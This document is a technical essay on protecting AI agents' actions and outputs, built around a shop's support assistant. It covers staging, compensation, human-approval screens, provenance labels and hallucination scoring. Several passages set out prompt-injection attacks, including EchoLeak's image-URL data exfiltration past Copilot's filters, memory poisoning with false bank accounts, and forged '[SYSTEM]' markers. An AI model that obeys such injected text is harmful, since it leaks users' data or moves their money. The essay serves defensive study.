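No private copy can show whether a bank will accept a payment, so *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) returns a message to the agent saying that the action is queued. GitHub returns an identifier that confirms only that it has recorded the request. The agent can refer to an issue that doesn't exist yet by using a temporary ID, which GitHub later replaces with the real number. The shop's assistant has the same problem when it drafts "we have refunded your order" after learning only that the refund is queued. The sentence will be true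 if the shop's code posts it after the payment succeeds.

The reply has to wait for confirmation of the refund, and GitHub supports such dependencies directly. An agent can make one write depend on another, so that it runs only if the earlier write succeeds and fails otherwise. GitHub does not reverse writes that have already succeeded.

This can leave a half-finished result. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that software above the tools cannot guarantee that two irreversible actions at different companies both happen or both fail, unless the companies' own systems support a joint commit. The shop can only choose which action to take first, and so which one will stand if the second fails. If it pays first and the forum then rejects the reply, the customer has the money and a staff member can write later.

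A success message from the payment service is not quite proof, either. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes how every component in a chain can do its job correctly while the lasting change differs from what someone approved. In its example, an agent marks an invoice as paid, and the database's success response allows further accounting work to start. The paper argues that a system should compare the approved outcome with the actual change before it allows anything else to proceed. In the shop, that means reading back the amount and order number before posting the reply.

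### Undoing an action afterwards

With compensation, the system acts immediately and runs a corrective action if something goes wrong later. Database researchers introduced the idea in 1987 under the name "saga". *POLAR* (2026) describes two recent versions for agents. SagaLLM prepares corrective actions when it builds a workflow and runs them in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS keeps a stack of completed actions that a separate undo agent can reverse. *POLAR* objects that neither shows the recovery path in advance, so nobody can audit it until the actions have run.

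Compensation avoids several drawbacks of staging because the agent receives real results. Mohammadi and colleagues use the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Their system can cancel the reservations, perhaps for a fee, so it makes them immediately and the agent sees the actual confirmations, but it holds back the email. If the flight booking fails, the system cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

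They also tested compensation for an email in 500 trials where a fault, such as a failed tool or a timeout, should have kept the email from going out. With compensation alone, the email went out in 400 trials. When the system held the email back, it never went out. Both approaches sent all 500 emails in a matching set of trials without faults. Two other designs that hold back messages also let no emails out during faults, once the researchers had programmed them for the email tool, so the benefit does not depend on this particular system. It does depend on correct labelling, since the email went out in 300 of the 500 trials when the researchers gave it the wrong class.

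Undoing one change can also destroy another. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a file from a saved copy erased edits someone else had made after the agent's change. In another, deleting a database table the agent had created also deleted a row added later, although the database then looked exactly as it had at the start. Merging the versions preserved later edits in separate paragraphs but could not reconcile overlapping ones. If the shop's assistant changed a delivery address and the customer then corrected it, restoring the old record would lose the correction.

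*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over time, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined. Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, propose combining staging with compensation. Effects should become visible only after validation, and if validation fails, the system should reverse or compensate for those it can recover. If an effect can't be recovered, as may be the case with a payment or a public message, compensation adds no protection beyond staging.

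### Asking a person first

Another safeguard is to require human approval before an action executes. OpenAI's library can save a paused run and resume it when a decision arrives, so a member of staff could approve the shop's refund the next morning. The quality of that decision depends heavily on what the approval screen shows.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* with 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Injected instructions lead the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

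Each volunteer used one of four approval screens and judged six unsafe and six harmless requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
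| The same facts, organised around the action's consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The benefit of reorganising it is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the last two screens differed by 7.9 percentage points, and the plausible range included no effect. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Real reviewers may do worse, because half of the requests in the study were unsafe, whereas a shop's staff might see hundreds of legitimate refund requests between two fraudulent ones.

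People who approve requests all day often stop reading them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these prompts probably involve safe, routine commands, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic also reports that automated review matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, though it reported this while explaining its decision to make automated review the default.

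*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval, some to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not explain what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners make permission decisions, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. It suggests that prompts should show whether an action is recoverable.

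That information could also determine when the system asks for approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends running routine reversible actions without asking, and requiring approval for irreversible or expensive ones. For actions in between, the system notifies the user and allows perhaps 30 seconds to cancel before the action is final. This is a staged write that treats silence as consent, so it protects only users who are watching. The shop might use it for a change to a staff note but require approval for large refunds. The approval screen would need to show more than "Refund €40?" A reviewer would be more likely to notice the attack if the screen showed that the parcel arrived yesterday and that the request came from someone other than the customer.

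### When displaying an answer has side effects

An answer can cause further actions as soon as it arrives. On GitHub, an @ sign before a username notifies that person, and a phrase such as "fixes #123" links the text to an issue. GitHub's input cleaning neutralises both. A less visible action can occur in chat windows and web pages, where the client (the program that displays the answer) may automatically fetch an image in the answer from another website. The image's address is then a sink, like the URL of a web page that the model requests.

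In 2025, Aim Security discovered a flaw of this kind, called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an organisation's emails and documents. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how the attack worked. An attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for the assistant. If Copilot later retrieved that email to answer a question, the instructions could make it put internal data into the address of an image. The employee's client then loaded the image, which sent the data out without the employee clicking on anything.

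The attack got around Copilot's existing classifier for injected instructions, its filter that removed links from answers, and its rule limiting where images could come from. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft fixed the flaw in its hosted service and reported no known exploitation against customers.

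The link filter correctly ran before the user saw the answer, but it missed some of what the client would treat as a link or an image. A safer approach is to limit what the client can do. *Trust No AI* (2024) reports that Amazon fixed a similar leak in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer displaying links. It also describes an earlier flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024. Exploiting that flaw required the user to click a link.

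The shop could display replies as plain text, or allow links only to its own site and its delivery companies. It would have to apply the same restriction to the screen where staff approve drafts, because if that screen loads images automatically, it can send the customer's address to an attacker before the reviewer decides.

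## Labels that record where data came from

Before a system releases a staged reply, it has to decide whether the reply's readers are allowed to know what it contains. The wording often doesn't settle this. If the assistant writes "we know this is a difficult time for you" on the public ticket, it may be ordinary politeness or may draw on the staff note about the customer's divorce. With provenance labels, software doesn't have to interpret the text, because it can calculate the reply's label from the labels of everything in the context.

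### Calculating the label of a reply

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, show how to represent the secrecy and integrity parts of a label as sets of people. The secrecy part lists everyone who may read the item, and the integrity part lists everyone who may have written some of it. For the support ticket, the labels could look like this:

| Item | Who may read it | Who may have written it |
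|---|---|---|
| Ticket | Everyone | Customer |
| Stranger's comment | Everyone | Stranger |
| Address and order history | Customer, staff | Staff |
| Help page | Everyone | Staff |
| Reply based on all four | Customer, staff | Customer, stranger, staff |

Two rules produce the last row. A person who reads the reply must be entitled to read everything that went into it, so the sets of readers intersect. Anyone who wrote part of the input may have influenced the result, so the sets of writers unite:

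readers(reply) = readers(x₁) ∩ readers(x₂) ∩ … ∩ readers(xₙ)

writers(reply) = writers(x₁) ∪ writers(x₂) ∪ … ∪ writers(xₙ)

Under the exit test, the system may send the reply only if everyone who can see the sink may read the reply, or readers(sink) ⊆ readers(reply). Everyone can see the public ticket, but only the customer and the staff may read this reply, so the test fails. The same text passes if the shop emails it to the customer, because {customer} ⊆ {customer, staff}.

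Integrity labels restrict actions in the same way. Suppose the refund tool accepts a request only if no one but the customer and the staff could have influenced it. The stranger wrote part of this context, so the tool refuses any refund the model requests after reading the comment.

The general form also covers other kinds of label. L(a) ⊑ L(b) means that information may flow from a to b, and ⊔ combines two labels into the least restrictive one that respects both. An output computed from x₁, …, xₙ has the label L(output) = L(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ L(xₙ), and the system may release it if L(output) ⊑ L(sink). In the simplest version, each part of the label has two levels, and information may flow from public to secret and from trusted to untrusted, but not back.

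In ordinary software, a programmer can trace which inputs a result depends on, but nobody can do this reliably for an LLM, because any word in the context may affect any word of the output. The safe assumption is that everything in the context influenced the reply. Under that assumption, the test gives the same result whether the reply quotes the customer's address or only says "thank you for your message".

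The labels have to stay outside the text that the model reads. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, point out that an attacker can type a marker such as "[SYSTEM]". A stranger posting on a forum can write "staff note" above a comment, but cannot change the forum's record of which account posted it. Their position paper shows that some forgery can succeed, but it reports no experiments and does not establish how often this happens. They also propose labelling the places where answers appear, so that a public chat may receive less than one open only to an organisation's logged-in members.

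### FIDES: labels inside the agent loop

Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built these rules into FIDES. It is a planner, the part of an agent that decides whether to query the model, call a tool or finish. In the shop, it would work as follows:

1. A tool fetches the comments on the ticket. Code around the tool labels each field separately, so the text of the stranger's comment is untrusted, while the time of posting can be trusted.
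2. The comment's label is more restrictive than that of the context, which so far contains only trusted material. FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. The model can pass that name to another tool without seeing the text. FIDES inserts the text, together with its label, just before the call.
4. If the model needs to know what the comment contains, it can open the variable, which makes the whole context untrusted from then on. Alternatively, it can send a question to a second LLM that has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable and inherits the comment's label.
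5. Before every tool call, ordinary code checks the labels. An action with consequences needs a trusted label. A call that sends data out may proceed only if all its recipients may read the data.

If the model opens the stranger's comment and then requests the refund, the request is untrusted and the code refuses it, however convincing the comment was. A developer can also set different requirements for different parts of a call. For example, when the assistant sends a message, the developer may require the choice of recipient to be trusted but allow untrusted text.

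By default, FIDES treats an answer to the user as having no consequences and checks only tool calls. That suits a private chat with someone who may see all the data. The shop publishes its answers, so it would have to post them through a tool or extend the check to the final answer, an option Costa and colleagues describe. The default also treats the user's message as trusted. The shop cannot fully trust a customer who is asking for money, so it would need a separate label for tickets.

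The checks follow only data that moves directly from one place to another, so they miss what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If the assistant closes a ticket whenever the private record shows that the parcel has arrived, anyone watching the forum learns about the delivery, even though no text from the record has left the system. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would rule out almost any visible action after the agent has read something private.

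They tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the benchmark of injected instructions described earlier. Against an ordinary planner without label checks, 152 injections succeeded, but none succeeded against either planner with the checks on. Two choices made this result easier to reach. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a real organization has no list of the attacks it will face. They also did not count attacks that only altered text without changing the agent's actions or exposing secrets. Altered text can be the main danger for an output guard, as in the phishing message that Blue41 planted in a bank assistant's reply.

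The checks also stopped many legitimate tasks. Averaged over the benchmark's four environments, the ordinary planner completed 84% of tasks without checks and 42% with them. FIDES, which hides untrusted data in variables until it is needed, completed 50% with checks. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, used the variables more skilfully and increased FIDES's lead over the ordinary planner from 8 to 16 percentage points.

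### SPA: the display as a sink

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) checks labels before any tool runs. The model first writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, query an isolated LLM, display something, choose between branches, and repeat. Code then calculates the label each step in the plan will have. Tool results never return to the planning model, so an injected comment cannot change the plan.

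The label of a step s combines the labels of its inputs with that of the decisions leading to it:

λ(s) = pc ⊔ λ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(xₙ)

The program-counter label, pc, covers those decisions. Suppose the plan is to check the order history and, if the parcel is lost, issue the refund and display "we have refunded your order". This message contains nothing from the private record, but it appears only if the record shows a lost parcel. SPA therefore labels the message private, which closes the gap that FIDES leaves open.

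SPA treats the user's display as a sink with its own policy. If a tool call would break a policy, SPA rejects the whole plan. If only a displayed item would break one, SPA replaces that item with a redaction marker and delivers the rest. For example, if the plan displays the refund period from the help page and then the customer's address, the user sees the refund period and a marker in place of the address.

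Girrens and Wang choose the milder response because displaying something has no external side effect in their design, but displaying something on the shop's public ticket does have one. SPA would correctly remove the address from the ticket, but it would also remove "we have refunded your order", because that sentence depends on the private record. The customer would then see a general statement about refund periods, with no indication of whether the refund had gone through. After redacting an item, the shop needs to check that the remaining text still answers the question.

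SPA's test results raise doubts about how much the labels add, because most of the protection came from fixing the plan in advance. With the label checks off, the system completed 53% of AgentDojo's tasks, and four of 949 attacks (0.4%) succeeded. With the checks on, no attack succeeded, but task completion fell to 29%. About half of the runs stopped because a plan would have passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted data.

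However, the benchmark probably understates what labels can do, because most of its attacks are meant to redirect the agent, and a fixed plan already resists those. A fixed plan does not help if the user asks the agent to pay an invoice and an attacker has changed the account number on it. The agent follows the plan but uses the attacker's account number, and only the integrity label exposes the problem.

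### GitHub's integrity filtering

GitHub applies integrity labels at the other end of the path, before the agent reads anything. Its Agentic Workflows hold an agent's writes in a buffer, as described earlier, and the same product can remove untrusted content from what the agent sees. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* defines five levels:

| Level | Content |
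|---|---|
| merged | Changes that the project has accepted into its main code |
| approved | Content from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private projects |
| unapproved | Content from other contributors, including first-time ones |
| none | Content from anonymous users and newcomers with no history |
| blocked | Content from users whom the project has blocked |

The project's maintainers set a minimum level for each workflow. An agent that rewrites code might see only merged material, while one that sorts incoming reports has to accept a lower level. Maintainers can raise a single item to "approved" with a tag or, if they enable this, an emoji such as a thumbs-up. A thumbs-down can hide an item and overrides any approval. Nothing can restore content from a blocked user.

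Beneath the levels are two rules about sets of tags. GitHub's secrecy tags work the opposite way from lists of readers, because each tag adds a restriction. With S for secrecy tags and I for integrity tags, the rules are:

- The agent may read an item if S(item) ⊆ S(agent) and I(item) ⊇ I(agent).
- The agent may write to a target if S(target) ⊇ S(agent) and I(target) ⊆ I(agent).

Suppose the shop's assistant has read the customer record and carries the tag "private:customer". The public ticket has no secrecy tags, so the write rule forbids the reply.

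A small reference monitor makes these comparisons without interpreting the tags. It only checks whether a string such as "approved:myorg/web-app" is in a set. A separate component contains the GitHub-specific logic and assigns the tags. GitHub calls this component a guard, although it only labels data and the monitor makes the decision. To connect another source, such as the project tracker Jira, a developer writes a new labelling component and leaves the monitor unchanged. This keeps the monitor small enough to test thoroughly, as Anderson's 1972 report required.

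In June 2026, GitHub enforced only the integrity half of this scheme. It tracked secrecy tags but did not act on them, so the labels would not have stopped the shop's reply from reaching the public ticket. GitHub Next described enforcing the secrecy tags as future work and acknowledged that the existing filter could not prevent leaks from one project to another. The filter would also treat everything posted from a maintainer's account as approved, even if an attacker had taken over the account.

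If the shop set the minimum to "approved", the filter would remove the stranger's comment, but it would also remove the ticket, because the customer is an outsider too. A member of staff would then have to approve each ticket before the assistant could read it.

### Over-labelling and its remedies

Suppose the assistant looks up the customer's order, and the customer then asks on the public ticket how long refunds take. The answer is on the public help page, but the context now also contains private data. The combined label therefore blocks any public reply, even one that copies the help page word for word. The same restriction applies to everything the assistant writes after reading a single private input.

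The problem gets worse if one label covers a large item. Suppose a customer's record contains an order history, which the customer may read, and staff notes, which the customer may not. If the shop gives the whole record a single label, its readers are {customer, staff} ∩ {staff} = {staff}, and the assistant cannot email customers about their own orders. Labelling each field solves this, provided that the shop keeps the staff notes out of the context when the assistant needs only the order date.

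When the context contains private data, the system can try to find out which inputs influenced the answer. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies the influential messages, then has the model write the answer again from those messages alone. For the question about refund periods, the model would see the ticket and the help page on the second run but not the customer record, so its answer could be labelled public. The label would be accurate because the model wrote the new answer without the record, although the choice of messages may itself reveal a little. The method requires extra analysis and a second run of the model. It also cannot help with "we have refunded your order", because the private record influenced that sentence.

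Another approach is to isolate the model that reads untrusted data, as FIDES does with its second LLM. This keeps the planning model's context clean, but the planner has to work with data it can't read. Even with all label checks off, FIDES completed 61% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 84% for the ordinary planner. An injected instruction could also still manipulate the isolated model, for example by making it return an empty summary, which the planner would pass on without detecting the problem.

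FIDES can limit the damage by restricting the form of the isolated model's answer. A yes or no carries one bit, too little to hold an instruction, so a developer may let it influence actions even if it comes from untrusted text. This works when the bit selects a harmless next step. It would be a mistake to ask whether the comments show that the parcel is lost and then pay if the answer is yes, because the stranger would need to control only that one bit to obtain the €40.

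The remaining possibility is deliberate release, which security researchers call declassification. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, add an exception to the exit test. Their system, FlowSeal, may write content c to destination d if

ℓ(c) ⊑ ℓ(d) or declassify(c, d) = SAFE

Here ℓ is the label, and declassify is a separate LLM that receives only the protected records and the proposed text, and returns SAFE or BLOCKED. Code triggers this check whenever protected data might reach a destination the owner has not approved, so the agent cannot skip it. The exception lets the assistant answer a general question after reading a private record, if the checker finds nothing in the answer that derives from the record.

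In exchange, the system's guarantee becomes conditional. Shim and colleagues prove that protected information can leave through a checked write only if the checker makes a mistake. The checker is harder to mislead because it does not see the rest of the conversation, but the agent it checks writes part of its input, a weakness it shares with the LLM guards for coding agents described earlier.

FlowSeal's checker also has to block text that confirms or paraphrases a protected record, so it would probably stop "we have refunded your order". The agent can then ask the data's owner for permission. When customers open a ticket, the shop could ask whether it may confirm refunds publicly.

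A narrower rule could avoid the second LLM. The shop could allow public replies to reveal whether a refund has gone through, and let the assistant choose from a few fixed sentences that say so. Ordinary code can enforce this rule, and the shop knows exactly what it is disclosing to forum readers, namely that the customer received a refund. Bhattarai and Vu recommend recording each release as a separate action in an audit log, so that people can later see who or what permitted it.

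### Labels the model sees and labels that code enforces

A simpler approach is to show the labels to the model and ask it to respect them. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) measured how well this works with six models, each acting as an office assistant over 60 simulated sessions. Each model encountered 150 items planted in outside documents, such as a false bank account for a supplier, which it might save in its memory and use weeks later. In the first condition, the memory had no labels. In the second, the model could see which entries were untrusted. In the third, code also prevented untrusted entries from starting an action without the user's approval.

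| Model | Attacks that succeeded without labels | With visible labels | With enforced labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 4.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Visible labels were almost enough for four models but clearly not enough for the other two. The models differed when they had no trusted entry to use. When the memory held both a trusted and an untrusted entry and the model used one, it chose the trusted one in all 990 cases. When only untrusted entries were available for an action, Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never used them, but Llama did in 347 of 349 cases. With enforcement, the few remaining attacks on Llama all went through confirmation prompts, where the simulated user approved one in ten of the planted values.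 When Motwani raised this to one in two, the success rate of attacks on Llama rose to 15.3%.

Even without an attack, enforcing the labels lowered the share of requests that the assistant completed correctly without involving the user to 86% for every model, from between 89% and 100% without labels. Much of the drop comes from the makeup of the test, in which 15 of the 105 requests (14%) were the first to depend on a legitimate fact from an outside document, and each of these required one exchange with the user.

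For the three most cautious models, visible labels without enforcement reduced the share more, to between 70% and 75%. The memory regularly merged entries on the same topic, and a merged entry took the lowest trust level of its parts. When a user confirmed a supplier's account, the confirmation could merge with an untrusted note and become untrusted, so the model asked for confirmation again. The enforced version avoided this over-labelling of stored data by never merging trusted and untrusted entries.

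Motwani's tests used fixed, simply worded attacks, made-up tasks and a simulated user. A real attacker would adapt the wording, which could make visible labels less effective on the models that followed them in these tests. The enforced rules do not depend on wording, so they should be less affected, except where they rely on a person's approval.

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, gave five open-weight models 450 tasks in which the right next action was clear. They added one statement to each task and varied only whether its source was marked as trusted or untrusted. Changing the marker altered the model's choice in 1.7% of cases when the statement supported the right action and in 5.4% when it suggested a wrong one.

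The models made errors in 6.7% of cases without the wrong statement, in 12.2% when it had a trusted marker, and in 9.5% when it had an untrusted marker. The untrusted marker therefore removed only about half of the added errors. These prompts all included an explicit policy about which sources the model could rely on. Without that policy, the error rate with an untrusted wrong statement was 14.9%. Liao and colleagues designed the tasks to be difficult, so these rates do not predict how often a deployed agent would fail. Still, as in Motwani's results, models took some account of a visible label, and how much varied by model.

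This amount can change when the shop updates its model, which is a practical problem. If the exit test runs in code, the label has the same effect whichever model writes the reply.

### Labels lost between agents

A label can also disappear when one agent summarises its findings for another. Bhattarai and Vu call this provenance laundering. A guess in one document becomes a fact in a summary and then an assumption in the next analysis. In the shop, the reception agent might read the stranger's comment and tell the refunds agent that "staff have asked for the address to be confirmed". The refunds agent then cannot tell that the request came from a stranger.

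Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) measured a related loss in *LaunderBench*. They wrote 100 sets of web pages about invented facts. Each set appears to offer several sources for a claim, but all the pages ultimately rely on one weak source, such as an anonymous forum post. Here, a model reads the sources and assigns a label for how well they support the claim.

When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly, it recognised the weak origin in 97 of the 100 sets. They then had it write a briefing in ordinary prose and answer from the briefing alone. The prose did not preserve the model's judgement, and 76 of the 100 answers presented the claim as established. When the researchers attached GPT-4o's own label to the briefing, only three did.

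When the labels were correct, a structured data field and a fixed English sentence worked equally well. With either format, four inexpensive models presented none of the weak claims as established and accepted all the well-supported claims in a control group. When the researchers instead told the models to explain in their own words how each claim was supported, the models still rejected every weak claim but accepted only 344 of 384 well-supported ones, because the free text added unnecessary doubts.

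Attaching a label does not correct a bad judgement. GPT-4o mini recognised only 23 of the 100 weak origins, and with its own labels attached, 73 of its answers still presented the claim as established. In another test, the researchers deliberately used a weak model to assign the labels. The next model accepted 159 of the 164 claims whose labels wrongly described the sources as independent, and none of the 236 claims with correct labels.

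A system can enforce the handoff as well as the label. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), agents write small programs in a language whose type checker rejects forbidden data flows before the program runs. One policy lets an agent add a bibliography entry only if the entry came from a particular database. The agent cannot construct such an entry itself, because only the database function produces values of the required type. Any agent it starts works under the same policy or a stricter one.

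In the shop, ordinary code could similarly give the reception agent's summary the combined label of everything that agent had read. The summary would then be labeled untrusted because the forum's records show that a stranger posted one of the comments, even if neither agent noticed anything suspicious.

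## Scores for whether an answer is consistent and supported

Labels control who may read a reply and whose text may influence it, but they cannot catch an invented refund deadline, such as two days when the help page says ten. To catch such an error, a guard has to compare the reply's meaning with that of its sources.

### Three questions and what each one needs

| Question | What the guard needs |
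|---|---|
| Does the answer contradict itself? | The answer |
| Do the sources support it? | The answer and the tool results |
| Does it address the request? | The answer and the request |

An answer can pass one of these tests and fail another. AWS's Amazon Bedrock documentation page *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* gives an example in which the source says that London is the capital of the UK and Tokyo is the capital of Japan. A user asks for the capital of Japan. The answer "The capital of Japan is London" addresses the question but contradicts the source. "The capital of UK is London" agrees with the source but doesn't answer the question.

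A guard can check a reply for self-contradiction using only the reply's text. It gives each pair of sentences (15 pairs in a six-sentence reply) to an entailment model, which classifies the relation between them as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Passing this test is weak evidence that the reply is accurate, because an invented deadline that appears only once contradicts nothing else in the reply.

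A guard has to wait for the tool results before it scores whether an answer is supported. "We have refunded your order" has no source until the refund tool reports success, so a guard that scored the sentence earlier would have to reject it even if the payment was about to go through. Later results can also show that earlier ones are wrong. For example, the order record may list a parcel as in transit while the delivery company's website shows that it arrived yesterday.

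### Testing each claim for entailment

Most support checks divide an answer into claims and test them separately. *Deepchecks* (2026), a description of a commercial product, gives the usual steps:

1. Split the answer into factual statements.
2. Retrieve the passages in the sources that are most relevant to each statement.
3. Score how strongly those passages entail the statement.
4. Combine the scores into one.

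Splitting an answer into claims matters because a sentence can be partly true. "We refunded €40 today, and you will have it in two days" makes claims about the amount, the date of payment and the date of arrival. The refund tool's response supports the amount and the date of payment, but the help page contradicts the date of arrival.

The last step determines how much one false claim counts. According to *GSAR* (2026), which reviews existing tools, the open-source library RAGAS calculates the share of statements that the sources support. A reply with nine supported claims and one invented deadline would score 0.9. One of the scores that Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested depends on the weakest sentence instead. With rⱼ for a sentence of the reply and d for a source document, its measure of support is:

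support = minⱼ max_d P(d entails rⱼ)

For each sentence, the guard finds the document that supports it best. The reply then gets the score of its worst-supported sentence, so the invented deadline would bring the whole reply close to 0. This is safer for a public reply, but a single mistake by the entailment model can block a good one. The formula also compares each sentence with one document at a time, so a correct sentence like "Your refund should arrive by 14 March" may fail because it combines the payment date from the refund tool with the ten days from the help page.

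Searching the sources for the same words or numbers is simpler but misses a common kind of error. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) examined the values that models fill in when they call tools. In two sets of tests, 51% and 57% of the hallucinated values also appeared in the conversation, often because the model had put a real value in the wrong place. Word matching had an AUROC of 0.670 in one set and 0.731 in the other. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct item, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the shop, the assistant might confirm a refund for order 1042 when the customer asked about order 1024, and word matching would miss the error because both numbers are in the customer record.

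### Semantic entropy

When a model invents an answer, it often invents a different one the next time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this observation into a score. The method has three steps:

1. Have the model answer the same question M times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question, as "ten days" and "refunds take ten days" do.
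3. Calculate the entropy over the groups, which is higher when the answers are spread more widely.

The formula is:

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x)

Here x is the model's input, and the sum covers every group of meanings c. P(c | x) is the probability that the model gives an answer in group c. The full method estimates it from the model's token probabilities. Some providers do not reveal those probabilities, so Farquhar and colleagues also propose a discrete version that uses the share of samples in each group.

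Suppose the shop samples ten answers to a question about refund times. Seven give ten days, two give five days and one gives two days. With natural logarithms, the discrete version yields:

SE = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80

The score would range from 0, if all ten answers agreed, to ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten differed. *HalluScan* (2026) divides by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, here 0.35. The shop would choose a limit and withhold any answer whose score exceeds it.

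In 2024, the method achieved an average AUROC of 0.790 with ten samples, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated over exact wording. The models included Llama 2 and Falcon, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. Farquhar and colleagues also left out the questions' source texts, because models that could read them made too few errors to study. The shop's assistant always has the help page in its context, so the figures don't show how well the method would work for that assistant. Researchers still use the method as a point of comparison, for example in the benchmark *OpenHalDet* (2026).

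Generating and comparing extra answers takes more computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) notes that the number of comparisons can grow with the square of the number of samples. Ten answers that all differ require 45 comparisons, each in both directions. With an agent, repeating the whole run would also repeat its tool calls, so ten samples could issue ten refunds. The guard therefore has to keep the tool results fixed and have the model rewrite only the reply. But then, if the assistant looked up the wrong order, all ten replies will rely on the same wrong record.

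The method misses false answers that the model gives consistently. If the model has learned that shops usually refund within five days and gives this wrong answer in all ten samples, the entropy is 0. Farquhar and colleagues designed the score for arbitrary errors and state that it does not help with systematic ones.

Grouping the answers can cause false alarms. When the researchers asked for the launch date of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service, some answers gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The software put them in separate groups, which made a correct answer look uncertain. Longer replies need extra steps because two good replies may mention different facts. The researchers split these replies into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question.

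### Embedding similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. The model that produces it has learned to give similar lists to texts on similar subjects. A guard can compare two embeddings a and b by the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The comparison is fast and takes little compute, and many software libraries use it with a fixed threshold.

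Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a guard of this kind from a production system, where it was meant to detect rewrites that changed an instruction. One test replaced "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" in a rule for patients with chest tightness. The two versions had a similarity of 0.9608, and the guard flagged only rewrites that scored below 0.60. It passed every rewrite in the test, including all 56 that changed the meaning and all 15 that were harmless.

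Reversing an instruction may take only one word, while a faithful paraphrase can replace almost all of them. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) tests a long sentence about research funding. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. The shop could therefore expect such a guard to score "we have refunded your order" and "we have not refunded your order" as very similar.

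Frias also tried nine embedding configurations with five thresholds taken from existing software. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on matching and non-matching pairs, had a median of 0.525, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and never exceeded 0.700. An evaluator in the LlamaIndex library accepts an answer as correct if its similarity to a reference answer is at least 0.8. It accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong answers, depending on the embedding configuration.

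The tests used only ten pairs per condition. They also showed that embeddings contain some information about meaning. When a reversal and a paraphrase shared the same number of words with the original, the two best configurations told them apart with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. A deployed guard can't rely on this because it can't control how many words the texts share.

Sinha found the same weakness with larger datasets. The method averaged embedding similarity, entailment and word matching, with a threshold set to flag about 95% of hallucinated answers, meaning those with false or unsupported content. When Sinha created the hallucinated answers by swapping in answers to other questions, the method flagged no faithful answers. When models had produced the errors, it flagged 100% of the faithful answers in one dataset, 88% in another and 50% in a third, though the last figure is based on only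 about 19 faithful texts. On the first of these datasets, each of the three components alone flagged at least 98% of the faithful answers. Embeddings may therefore help a guard detect replies about the wrong subject, but they are poor evidence that the sources support a reply.

### Language models as judges

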